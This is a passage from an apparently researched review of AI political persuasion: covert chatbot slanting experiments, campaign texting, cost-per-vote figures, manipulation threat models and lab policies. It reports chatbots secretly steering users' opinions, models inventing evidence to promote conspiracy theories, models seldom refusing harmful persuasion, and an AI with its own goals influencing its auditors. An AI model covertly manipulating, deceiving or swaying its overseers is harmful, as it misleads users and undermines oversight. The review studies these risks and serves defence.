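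The researchers' own figure, from unrounded data, is 0.068 SD, with an interval from zero to 0.136. If the chatbot had reached everyone, its effect would have doubled but still been less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Failure to reach people therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the gap between stealth and open persuasion, and the remaining factor of about five comes from how little the arguments moved the people who received them.

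Those people weren't necessarily resisting. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. They also appeared in the middle of a conversation about something else, often weeks before the final survey. Other results from the same project suggest that both things mattered:

| Who was in the comparison | Effect (SD) |
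|---|---|
| Everyone in the stealth group | 0.034 |
| People who received at least one stealth argument | 0.068 |
| People who received one and had a conversation with an opening for the subject in the day before the survey | 0.14 |
| People paid to discuss social media with a secretly slanted chatbot | 0.17 |
| People who had one open conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

The third row fits the idea that the effects of stealth arguments fade quickly, but it is weak evidence. Who was in that comparison depended on how people chose to use the chatbot, so those included may have differed from the rest in other ways.

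The fourth row comes from a test the researchers ran during the first four weeks. They secretly instructed the chatbot to tell some participants that social media is good for mental health and to give the others a balanced account, then paid everyone to discuss social media with it. The slanted version shifted opinions, so hiding a chatbot's aim doesn't by itself make it unpersuasive. The subject and the comparison group differed from those in the main experiment, but the most obvious reason for the larger effect is that people had a whole conversation about the subject. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and after about nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero.

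Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who received more stealth arguments changed their views more. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks under the hidden instructions and counted how often the chatbot would have raised basic income. They used this predicted count rather than the number of arguments each person actually received because people who often talk about money may differ from those who don't. The third of participants with the highest predicted counts later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but the effect was no larger in the first group.

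This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. If every persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the effect in the top third would have been only about 0.03 SD larger than in the bottom third. The experiment was too imprecise to detect such a small difference.

### Did people with strong views resist?

People with strong views on basic income responded to the stealth arguments about as much as people near the middle of the scale. The open conversation may have moved people with strong views slightly less, but that pattern was no longer reliable once the researchers excluded people who started out neutral.

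The stealth arguments moved opponents of basic income further than supporters (0.057 SD against 0.022), but the chatbot also raised the subject with opponents more often, in 3.0 conversations on average compared with 1.8, because arguments in favour were easier to fit in. In the open conversations, where both groups heard a full case, supporters were quite willing to change their minds and moved further than opponents (0.42 SD against 0.22).

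None of this is a strong test of identity-protective reasoning, because politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas similar to basic income.

### What the hidden arguments cost

Although the chatbot's instructions were restrained, the stealth group were more likely than users of the ordinary version to say that the service felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (0.11 SD each).

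These differences in what people said are small, and their behaviour didn't clearly change. The stealth group trusted the service as much as everyone else and sent about as many messages. But the researchers were paying them to use it. A commercial chatbot's users can switch freely to a rival, so a company might lose more of them.

A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably annoy people more. The open conversation about basic income seemed much more biased (by 1.28 SD) and much more like an attempt to persuade (by 1.55 SD) than a conversation about autumn. The researchers also had a model write openly persuasive replies to messages that the stealth chatbot had answered. A second model, trained to predict which replies users prefer, scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of pairs. So a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to make its chatbot say little about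 politics, which is part of why the stealth arguments were weak.

### Would a real company do better or worse?

In several ways, the experiment made persuasion easier than it would be in a real attempt. Velez and colleagues picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change and which comes up fairly often. On their service, 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems, compared with 0.7% about the war in Iran, 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. They also paid people to keep talking and added features that steered them towards economics.

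But a determined company could use methods that the researchers left out. They changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't feed it slanted sources or train it to persuade, although training made models considerably more persuasive in the British experiments. Participants had used the service for only about four weeks beforehand, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information. A company could also push users to the left or right in general instead of on one issue, which would give it far more chances to persuade them but would also give outsiders far more slanted answers to find.

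The voters in the experiment, who were recruited by email, may have been harder to persuade than people who usually take part in online studies. In a trial before the launch, on members of the survey site Prolific, one open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.36 SD among the voters. The conversations may have differed in other ways, but the gap gives reason to suspect that survey experiments overstate even the effect of a conversation that is guaranteed to happen.

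### When voters raise the subject themselves

A chatbot doesn't have to look for an opening if the user asks about politics. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely:

| Conversations | What they were about | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, United States, April and May 2026 | Politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| Claude, United States, one week in September 2026 | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
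| The same week | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| The same week | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Claude, United States, Election Day 2026 | Politics in a broad sense | About 10% |
| The same day | Elections or voting | More than 5% |
| Collections of Grok and ChatGPT conversations | Political questions | 5% to 18% |

The spring figure comes from Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, which also found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The September figures are from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analysed 250,000 conversations. The share of people asking how to vote, 0.01%, is a rough estimate because it represents only about 25 conversations. The Election Day figures are from Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The highest estimate is by the political scientist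 Jonathan Nagler, whose work Bode and Groome (2026) describe in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. He too found that people ask for facts much more often than for judgements.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of politics. A question about a government benefit counts as politics in the broad Claude figure but not in the narrow one. The products also have different users, and people may turn to Grok for politics more than to Claude because Grok is part of a social network where they already argue about the news.

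Shares of conversations also understate how many people are involved. Someone who asks about the election in one of 200 chatbot conversations over the autumn barely raises the share, but that one answer could still decide their vote. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of American adults, or roughly 20 million people, had used chatbots to get election information. That survey came out in October, before the rise on Election Day.

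The share of Claude conversations about elections was about ten times higher on Election Day than in late September. This timing matters because the effects of political persuasion fade. A chatbot that rarely discusses elections in a normal week may discuss them with many people too close to the vote for those effects to wear off.

Some people do ask AI whom to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who asked Claude about the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman. The advice served Taylor's own goal, so her party loyalty gave her no reason to resist it. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that chatbots have been recommending candidates and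 getting facts about voting wrong.

Velez and colleagues expect people who bring up politics with a chatbot to be unusually interested in politics, and so harder to persuade. That is plausible for a Senate race, but less so for a judicial race where even keen voters have never heard of the judge. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. The field experiment can't show how far a slanted answer would move people who ask for such help, because its chatbot usually had to raise the subject itself.

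### Texts from a campaign's chatbot

In 2026, some campaigns used AI to hold text-message conversations with voters instead of waiting for voters to ask questions. Typically, a person writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI this way. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel listened to (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

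One campaign that used AI to text voters reported that only 1.7% of those it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026, in the blog post *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). For every 100,000 voters targeted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. An hour of texting may include long pauses, but some of these people probably spent more time with the AI than participants in most experiments did.

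Vector Political, which sells the technology, gives a higher figure. One of its partners says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that 5% to 10% of people respond. He also says that the company sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. Both could be true if the company texted each person several times or didn't count short replies as conversations.

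These rates measure attention and don't show whether anyone changed their vote. People who reply may already like the candidate or may only be complaining. But the rates explain why AI hasn't made persuasion nearly free for campaigns, even though the text costs almost nothing. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 with traditional methods. That estimate includes the cost of getting people's attention.

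### Is AI persuasion missing from the real world?

Tadepalli thinks experiments have greatly exaggerated what AI persuasion can do. He argues that if campaigns and governments had a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds none in elections or on social media.

His main evidence is the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

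This counts against an enormous effect, but it is a poor test of a modest one. Like any other advertisement, an AI-generated one gives viewers no way to raise an objection and get an answer. The October polls would already have included anyone it persuaded in September. Parties also choose where to spend their money, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without that spending.

Polls also go wrong for many reasons. Before the election, Dimock (2026) warned in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* about fake respondents and surveys that use AI in place of people. If a campaign texted every voter, 1.7% replied, and a tenth of those switched to its side, its share of the vote would rise by less than 0.2 points, which is too small to detect in polls with an error of four points.

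Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations, in which governments or their contractors pose as ordinary people online. OpenAI's first report on these operations, in 2024, described five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

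These operations failed to reach people, so we don't know what would have happened if real users had read the posts. They are also weak evidence about current operations, because models have become much better since 2024. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones. Tadepalli adds that he has never seen a fake account change anyone's mind on social media, but people who change their minds after reading a post rarely announce it.

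His explanation is that participants in experiments have agreed to pay attention, while voters and social media users haven't. The field experiment, published a week after his post, supports this. His suggestion that people who volunteer for studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly is less convincing, since AI also shifted the views of conspiracy believers who called their theory very important to them.

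### When campaigns do reach people

Even when campaigns reach voters, they often fail to persuade them. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on methods such as door-to-door canvassing, phone calls and mail. They concluded that, on average, contact had about zero effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Contact months before the vote sometimes had an effect at first, but this faded before election day. Campaigns did better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label.

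Identity-protective reasoning would produce this pattern, since voting for the other party's candidate is a much clearer act of disloyalty than choosing between two candidates from one's own. But sensible reliance on party labels would also produce it, as would having already heard the arguments, and the experiments can't separate these explanations.

AI might do better than the canvassers did. Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot moved likely Trump voters towards Harris, but they measured the shift immediately after a conversation that was guaranteed to happen. The older experiments measured how people said they would vote, or had voted, often days or weeks after the contact. A shift like the one towards Harris could still fade or change no votes.

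Older evidence suggests that a chatbot could most easily influence votes in judicial races and on ballot measures, where people are also more inclined to ask it for help deciding. Researchers could measure this risk by slanting a chatbot's answers for a random half of the people who ask about a contest, then comparing the effect in a race for judge with the effect in a race for Congress. Doing this in a real election could change who wins, so they would probably have to invent the candidates.

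## What does this mean for threat models of mass opinion manipulation?

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and what could stop them. The main difficulty in changing millions of minds with AI is usually getting people into a conversation, and identity is a smaller obstacle. Starting those conversations is hardly a problem for someone who needs to persuade only a handful of officials, and it is easier for someone who wants to rouse people who already agree.

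### Reach, effect and retention

The change in a whole population's opinion is roughly the product of three numbers:

population shift = reach × effect × retention

Reach is the share of people who have the conversation, and retention is the share of the effect that lasts until the day that matters, such as election day. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters to talk with a chatbot, the chatbot wins over 10 in every 100 of them, and 40% of that gain lasts until the vote. The campaign gains 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.08 percentage points, or 4,000 votes among 5 million voters.

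Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, but some are much harder to double than others. Raising a 10-point effect to 20 points would take about two million times as much computing power, if the trend in the British experiments continued. Reaching 4% of voters instead of 2% would also double the result.

In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation about basic income won 21 votes in every 100 on the study's ballot question, while eight weeks of hidden arguments won 1, counting the people the arguments never reached. Open persuasion would therefore have to reach about 5% of voters (1 ÷ 21) to win as many votes as hidden persuasion aimed at all of them.

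That 5% is a rough figure. Open persuasion would have to reach 18% of voters if the true stealth gain were 3.7 points, the top of its 95% interval, and none if stealth had no effect. Using the effects on the attitude scale (0.36 and 0.034 SD) instead gives 9%. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, and if only 40% of it lasted a month, the figure would be 12%.

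Here is what the same numbers would mean for a campaign that texts every voter and for a company whose chatbot has as many users as ChatGPT:

| Scenario | Reach | Effect (points) | Retention | Population shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign texts everyone on the eve of the vote | 1.7% | 21 | 100% | 0.36 |
| Campaign texts everyone a month earlier | 1.7% | 21 | 40% | 0.14 |
| Company's chatbot slips in arguments for eight weeks | 44% | 1 | Already counted | 0.44 |

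The campaign's figures are generous because they count everyone who replies to a text as having a full conversation. All three rows are also based on a single policy, and the researchers expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

### What it costs to win a vote

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) adds monetary costs to this kind of calculation. It uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. People have to receive a message before they can accept it, but most studies of AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message.

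To measure acceptance, Chen and colleagues had 5,198 people either talk with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watch a three-minute video of a teacher, or watch an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for lower college fees. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. In a second experiment covering three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements.

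To measure the cost of receiving the message, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with an AI. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. They then offered people $1 to take part, and also priced a conversation with members of the survey site Prolific. Dividing the cost of each contact by its lasting effect gives the cost of a vote:

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per vote |
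|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

AI looks cheaper than advertising here mainly because Chen and colleagues assumed that 100% of the chatbot's measured effect would carry over to the real world, but only 1% of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate the figure for advertisements, and 1% was the lowest answer. With the median answer, 14%, an advertisement would win a vote for about $7, far less than any of the chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because the people who came through Meta engaged with it less than the Prolific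 members did.

Newer models would improve the chatbot's figures somewhat, though they wouldn't make people any more willing to start a conversation. When Chen and colleagues tested models from August 2025 on the same question about college fees, conversations immediately raised support by 20 points, compared with 13 in the earlier experiment. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost of a vote through an ordinary Meta advertisement would fall from $74 to about $48.

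### Campaigns and foreign states

The main limit on a campaign is getting people to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. At the prices they paid, that would cost roughly $4 million, which a national campaign could easily afford.

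More money wouldn't help much once everyone had seen the advertisement. In a state with 5 million adults, the same response rate would give a campaign about 44,000 conversations and 2,200 votes. That could decide a very close race, but most races aren't that close.

A campaign could do better by choosing whom to talk to. The canvassing group Working America ran field experiments early in an election to find out which voters its canvassers could persuade (Kalla and Broockman 2017). In one state, targeting based on these experiments won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. In the British experiments, giving a chatbot information about the person it was already talking to added less than half a point. AI would make experiments like Working America's much cheaper, because a campaign could hold thousands of test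 conversations without hiring canvassers.

Foreign states face the same shortage of attention, and they also have to hide who they are. According to reports cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public. The need for many human operators used to limit such work, and AI removes that need. Each conversation still requires a stranger willing to talk, and a state that is caught may discredit the position it argued for.

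### A company that steers its own chatbot

A company with a popular chatbot already has people's attention, but it would have difficulty finding chances to influence their opinions without being noticed. In the field experiment, there were few natural openings to bring up basic income, and elections came up even less often. Although the experiment ran in the months before the 2026 midterms, only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform were about them.

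A determined company might achieve more than the estimated shift of 0.44 points. The stealth arguments seemed to work better on people who already trusted the platform (0.060 SD) than on people who didn't (0.021 SD), though this difference could easily be due to chance. Many people have used their chatbot for years, and may trust it more than participants trusted a service they had known for four weeks. In a two-sided vote, a shift of 0.44 points would also change the margin by 0.88 points, because each vote one side gains is lost by the other.

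If the company argued more openly, it would have a much larger effect, but users would notice and might leave. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could also detect it by asking the same questions regularly and looking for a political shift in the answers. This would work well if the company slanted everyone's answers, but less well if the chatbot slanted them only for users it had identified as undecided voters, because auditors would then need accounts with realistic histories.

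For this threat, the limit is partly social because it depends on auditors checking, journalists reporting the findings, and users having another chatbot to switch to.

### Swarms on social media

An AI swarm is a large group of AI-run accounts that pose as independent people and work together. These accounts can post any amount at almost no cost, but that doesn't by itself solve the problem of reach, because most posts by unknown accounts on social media get very little attention. In the British experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o had about 70% of the effect of a conversation with it, but the researchers were paying people to read the message.

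Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI already writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums, and that users summon chatbots into public arguments. A summoned chatbot may have more influence than a swarm, because somebody has asked for its answer and others in the thread may read it. The company that runs the chatbot controls what it writes, so summoned chatbots give the company another way to steer its users.

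A swarm's greatest advantage may be that it can fake agreement. The barber in Kahan's example keeps to the local view of climate change because he can see what his neighbours think. If hundreds of accounts that looked like rural conservatives began to say that the climate science was sound, he might conclude that it was now safe to believe it. Identity-protective reasoning would then help the persuader. For this to work, the swarm would have to convince real members of the group that its accounts belonged to fellow members, and keep the platform from removing them. The experiments on AI conversations don't test faked agreement, so we can't use them to estimate the size of its effect.

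### A few decision-makers

The number of people an AI can reach is hardly a limit when the target is a committee. Suppose nine officials are about to reject a proposal by five votes to four, and an AI gives each of the five opponents a 10% chance of changing sides. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and one is enough to reverse the decision. By contrast, an AI that won over 10% of the people it talked to but reached only 1% of the public would shift public opinion by 0.1 percentage points.

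Persuasion here is limited by how hard it is to change the officials' minds. They usually know their subject and have advisers who can check what an AI tells them. But knowledge seems to give only modest protection. In the contest between AI and skilled humans, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among people who knew relatively a lot. Both groups were ordinary members of the British public, and a specialist might be much harder to persuade. The figures also measure only the AI's lead over humans, not its whole effect.

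Identity probably limits AI persuasion most among politicians. Voters can change their minds in private, but legislators vote in public and can lose their seats for changing position, as Bob Inglis did on climate change. Identity protects civil servants, investors and company boards less, because many of their important decisions don't signal loyalty to any group.

Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI with goals of its own could try to influence the people who audit it. Auditors can't ignore the AI, because their work includes reading what it writes. Limits on attention and reach therefore don't protect them, and they have to rely on evidence that doesn't come from the AI.

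### Rousing people who already agree

Persuaders can avoid much of the resistance that comes from identity by choosing subjects that don't involve it, such as judicial races and obscure ballot measures. They can also get people to act without changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested the second approach on 14,779 British adults, using real petitions on eight causes, including nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. Some people talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that urged them to sign, and others talked with one about something neutral. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

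The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also increased donations to the organisation by 8 pence on average. Opinions moved much less. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 SD.

How much a kind of conversation changed opinions was almost uncorrelated with how much action it produced (r = 0.05 and r = 0.18 in the two experiments), though 15 and eight kinds of conversation are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The results on learning are clearer. Where people reported learning more, their opinions moved further (r = 0.87 in the first experiment), but they were no more likely to sign (r = −0.15).

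In the second experiment, a chatbot that relied on facts raised signing by 16.2 points. Asking for a small commitment before a larger one raised it by 20.6 points, and helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2. Letting the chatbot combine every strategy worked best, raising signing by 23.7 points. But even facts, the weakest strategy, had a large effect, so the choice of technique mattered less than having the conversation.

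The split seems to arise mainly because different people responded. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Suppose 40 people in a room of 100 support a petition, and a chatbot persuades an extra 20% of them to sign. The petition gains eight signatures without anyone changing their mind. The supporters have no reason to resist, because signing fits what they already believe and may please their friends.

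Reach is also less of a problem for mobilisation. The people most likely to answer a campaign's text probably already like the candidate, which makes them a poor audience for persuasion but the people a campaign wants to vote, donate or volunteer. Retention matters less too, since a supporter has to sign or vote only once.

The experiments still provide little evidence about more demanding political actions. Signing a petition takes a minute or two, and participants were already being paid for their time. Going to a polling station or joining a protest takes much more effort, so a seven-minute chat may have far less effect on whether people do either. Even so, the result means that researchers who measure only opinions could miss a large part of what AI can do in politics.

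### Changing which claims belong to a group

Identity could even help a persuader if the group itself adopted the claim. After winning over a dozen commentators whom a party's supporters trust, a persuader wouldn't need to talk to the commentators' millions of followers. The commentators would provide the reach in the formula, and by repeating the claim they would keep retention high.

AI could help get a group to adopt a claim by drafting arguments that suit the group's values, making the claim look popular among its members, or persuading its commentators directly. But commentators risk losing their audiences if they adopt a claim too early. Researchers haven't measured how often AI could change a group's position. Doing so is probably the hardest of the routes to mass manipulation considered here, but it could have the most lasting effects, because members of the group would then resist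 attempts to correct the claim.

### Do rival persuaders cancel out?

Many political contests have a persuader on each side. If two campaigns use equally good AI on the same people at the same time, their effects should roughly cancel out. In practice, the difference between them would depend on all three parts of the formula. With a 10-point effect and 40% retention, a campaign that reached 5% of voters would gain 0.20 points, and a rival that reached 3% would win back 0.12. Timing could matter more. If both reached 5%, but one talked to voters a month before the election and the other the day before, the later campaign would gain 0.3 points more.

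Some positions may also be easier to argue for. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were substantially more persuasive when arguing for a higher minimum wage and lower college fees for immigrants than when arguing against them. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, arguments for basic income were easier to fit into conversations than arguments against it. Democrats tend to favour the two policies Chen and colleagues tested, but all three policies also involve the government giving people something, which may be easier to defend. Either way, two equally capable chatbots arguing opposite sides might not cancel out each other's effects.

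A side that has only human persuaders can't easily catch up, since even coaching left the elite debaters well behind the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore worry that contests could depend on who has access to the most powerful AI, so that a campaign or lobbying firm could beat a rival whose case is stronger. In a mass campaign, the advantage would be small: if the AI's 4.6-point lead over human experts applied to 5% of voters and 40% of it lasted, it would average 0.09 points across all voters. The advantage would matter more in front of a committee, where everyone who votes hears the arguments.

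Competition offers little protection against a company that steers its own chatbot, because no rival takes part in the conversation. It also doesn't fully cancel the effects of mobilisation. If both parties use AI to rouse their own supporters, the election result may stay the same, but more people on each side will donate, sign petitions and campaign.

### How OpenAI, Google and the EU treat the risk

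OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main dangers of advanced AI. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, reserved its highest risk rating for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Today's models are far below that level, since even the most persuasive ones fail to change most opponents' minds.

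OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion as a category and now tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company will deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

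Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI should still track persuasion, even though society has to deal with many aspects of it. Another critic, Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The policy could change again, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, the company was still using the existing framework to classify its model Astra, according to its *Path to Astra*.

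By contrast, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if large-scale severe harm could reasonably follow. The framework recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, reasoning that manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. The evidence on how long persuasion lasts and how many people it reaches supports that reasoning for mass persuasion, but a persuader who targeted a committee could do serious damage within hours.

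Google DeepMind has also developed a test for manipulation, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) applies to Gemini 3 Pro. The test measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether they work (Google DeepMind, 2026). It compares people who talk with a model told to steer them, people who talk with a model given no explicit instruction to do so, and people who use no AI. It also measures what people do afterwards, which is sensible because opinions predicted action only weakly in the petition experiments. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation and testing by outsiders.

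A formal threshold doesn't guarantee a cautious model. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the research group FAR.AI asked models to persuade people of clearly harmful things. Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried to persuade in only 35% of cases. GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each tried in fewer than 10%, even though OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework. The test measured willingness, not success, and all three companies have since released newer models.

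The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers more of the threats described here. The 2025 text lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that the makers of the most advanced models have to assess. This risk includes attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of important decision-makers as well as large populations. OpenAI signed the code, so it has agreed to assess a risk that its own framework leaves out.

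The two companies' policies address different parts of the formula. OpenAI's limits on political campaigning reduce reach, at least among customers who obey them, while Google's tests measure effect. Neither policy deals well with a company that steers its own users. Google defines misuse as outsiders exploiting its models and relies on background checks and access controls to stop its own staff. Those controls wouldn't stop a decision by the company's leaders, so outside auditors would have to guard against that.

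## Can AI correct false beliefs that are tied to identity as well as it can spread them?

AI can talk people into a conspiracy theory about as well as it can talk them out of one, at least when they start out unsure about it. It can also weaken false beliefs that fit people's party loyalties. But the main experiments on deception included only people who were unsure, so we don't know how well AI could spread a falsehood among people whose loyalties give them a reason to accept or reject it.

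### The same model arguing both ways

The most direct comparison comes from four experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI restated each theory in one sentence, and the researchers kept only people who rated their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned each person to talk with an AI that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, they told the AI it could invent evidence, whichever side it argued.

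| Model | Average rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Average fall when it argued against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retrained to remove its safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, neither side had a consistent advantage. The standard version of GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to, as often as the retrained version, so its safeguards made almost no difference. The experiments had no control group, but people in control groups in earlier experiments hardly changed their beliefs, so most of the changes in belief probably came from the conversations.

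People didn't seem to notice when the AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments slightly higher when it promoted the theory (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative. This may be because they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the AI was agreeing with them only when it promoted the theory.

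Political identity, conservatism and religiosity were not reliably associated with how much the AI could change people's beliefs. This is weak evidence about identity-protective reasoning, because someone who is unsure whether the government is hiding aliens at Area 51 probably doesn't have friendships that depend on the answer.

### Where the truth had an advantage

Corrections were more likely to produce large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues found the same pattern in the later experiments. They suggest that promotion persuades many people that a theory may have some merit, while correction persuades a smaller number to abandon it.

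Part of this difference may come from the scale, because participants in the first experiment started at 55 on average and so had a little more room to move down than up. For example, someone who started at 65 could fall by 40 points but couldn't rise by 40.

The advantage was clearer in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a correction, the share who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would probably post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, they changed private beliefs as much as the corrections did, but the share who would probably post in favour rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance.

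These are only intentions, since nobody posted anything. A likely explanation for the difference is that people fear looking foolish if they spread a claim that turns out to be false. Even people whose private belief hadn't moved in the AI's direction showed the same difference in what they would post.

Among committed believers whose friends share their false belief, the fear of embarrassment might suppress corrections instead of the falsehood. If Kahan's barber came to accept the climate science, for example, he would risk losing customers by posting about it. Researchers could test this by asking believers to write a post for friends who agree with them.

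Correction also reversed the effect of deception. After the AI had tried to persuade participants of a theory, all of them learned that it had probably misled them and then talked to another AI, which rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% sure that the government controls behaviour with "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly hidden in the trails that aircraft leave. GPT-4o raised this to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%.

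The correction took place under nearly ideal conditions. It came within minutes and began with an admission that the first AI may have lied, and the second AI could read the whole earlier conversation. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get any of this. In a more realistic test, a different service would discuss the theory with the person a month later, without knowing what the first had told them.

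### Telling the model to be accurate

Instructing an AI to be truthful can make it much better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Corrections worked about as well as before, but the average effect of promoting a conspiracy theory fell by roughly two thirds, to 4.6 points.

This happened partly because the AI didn't promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In many of these, it began by setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, it had 64% of its usual effect, so its arguments had also become weaker.

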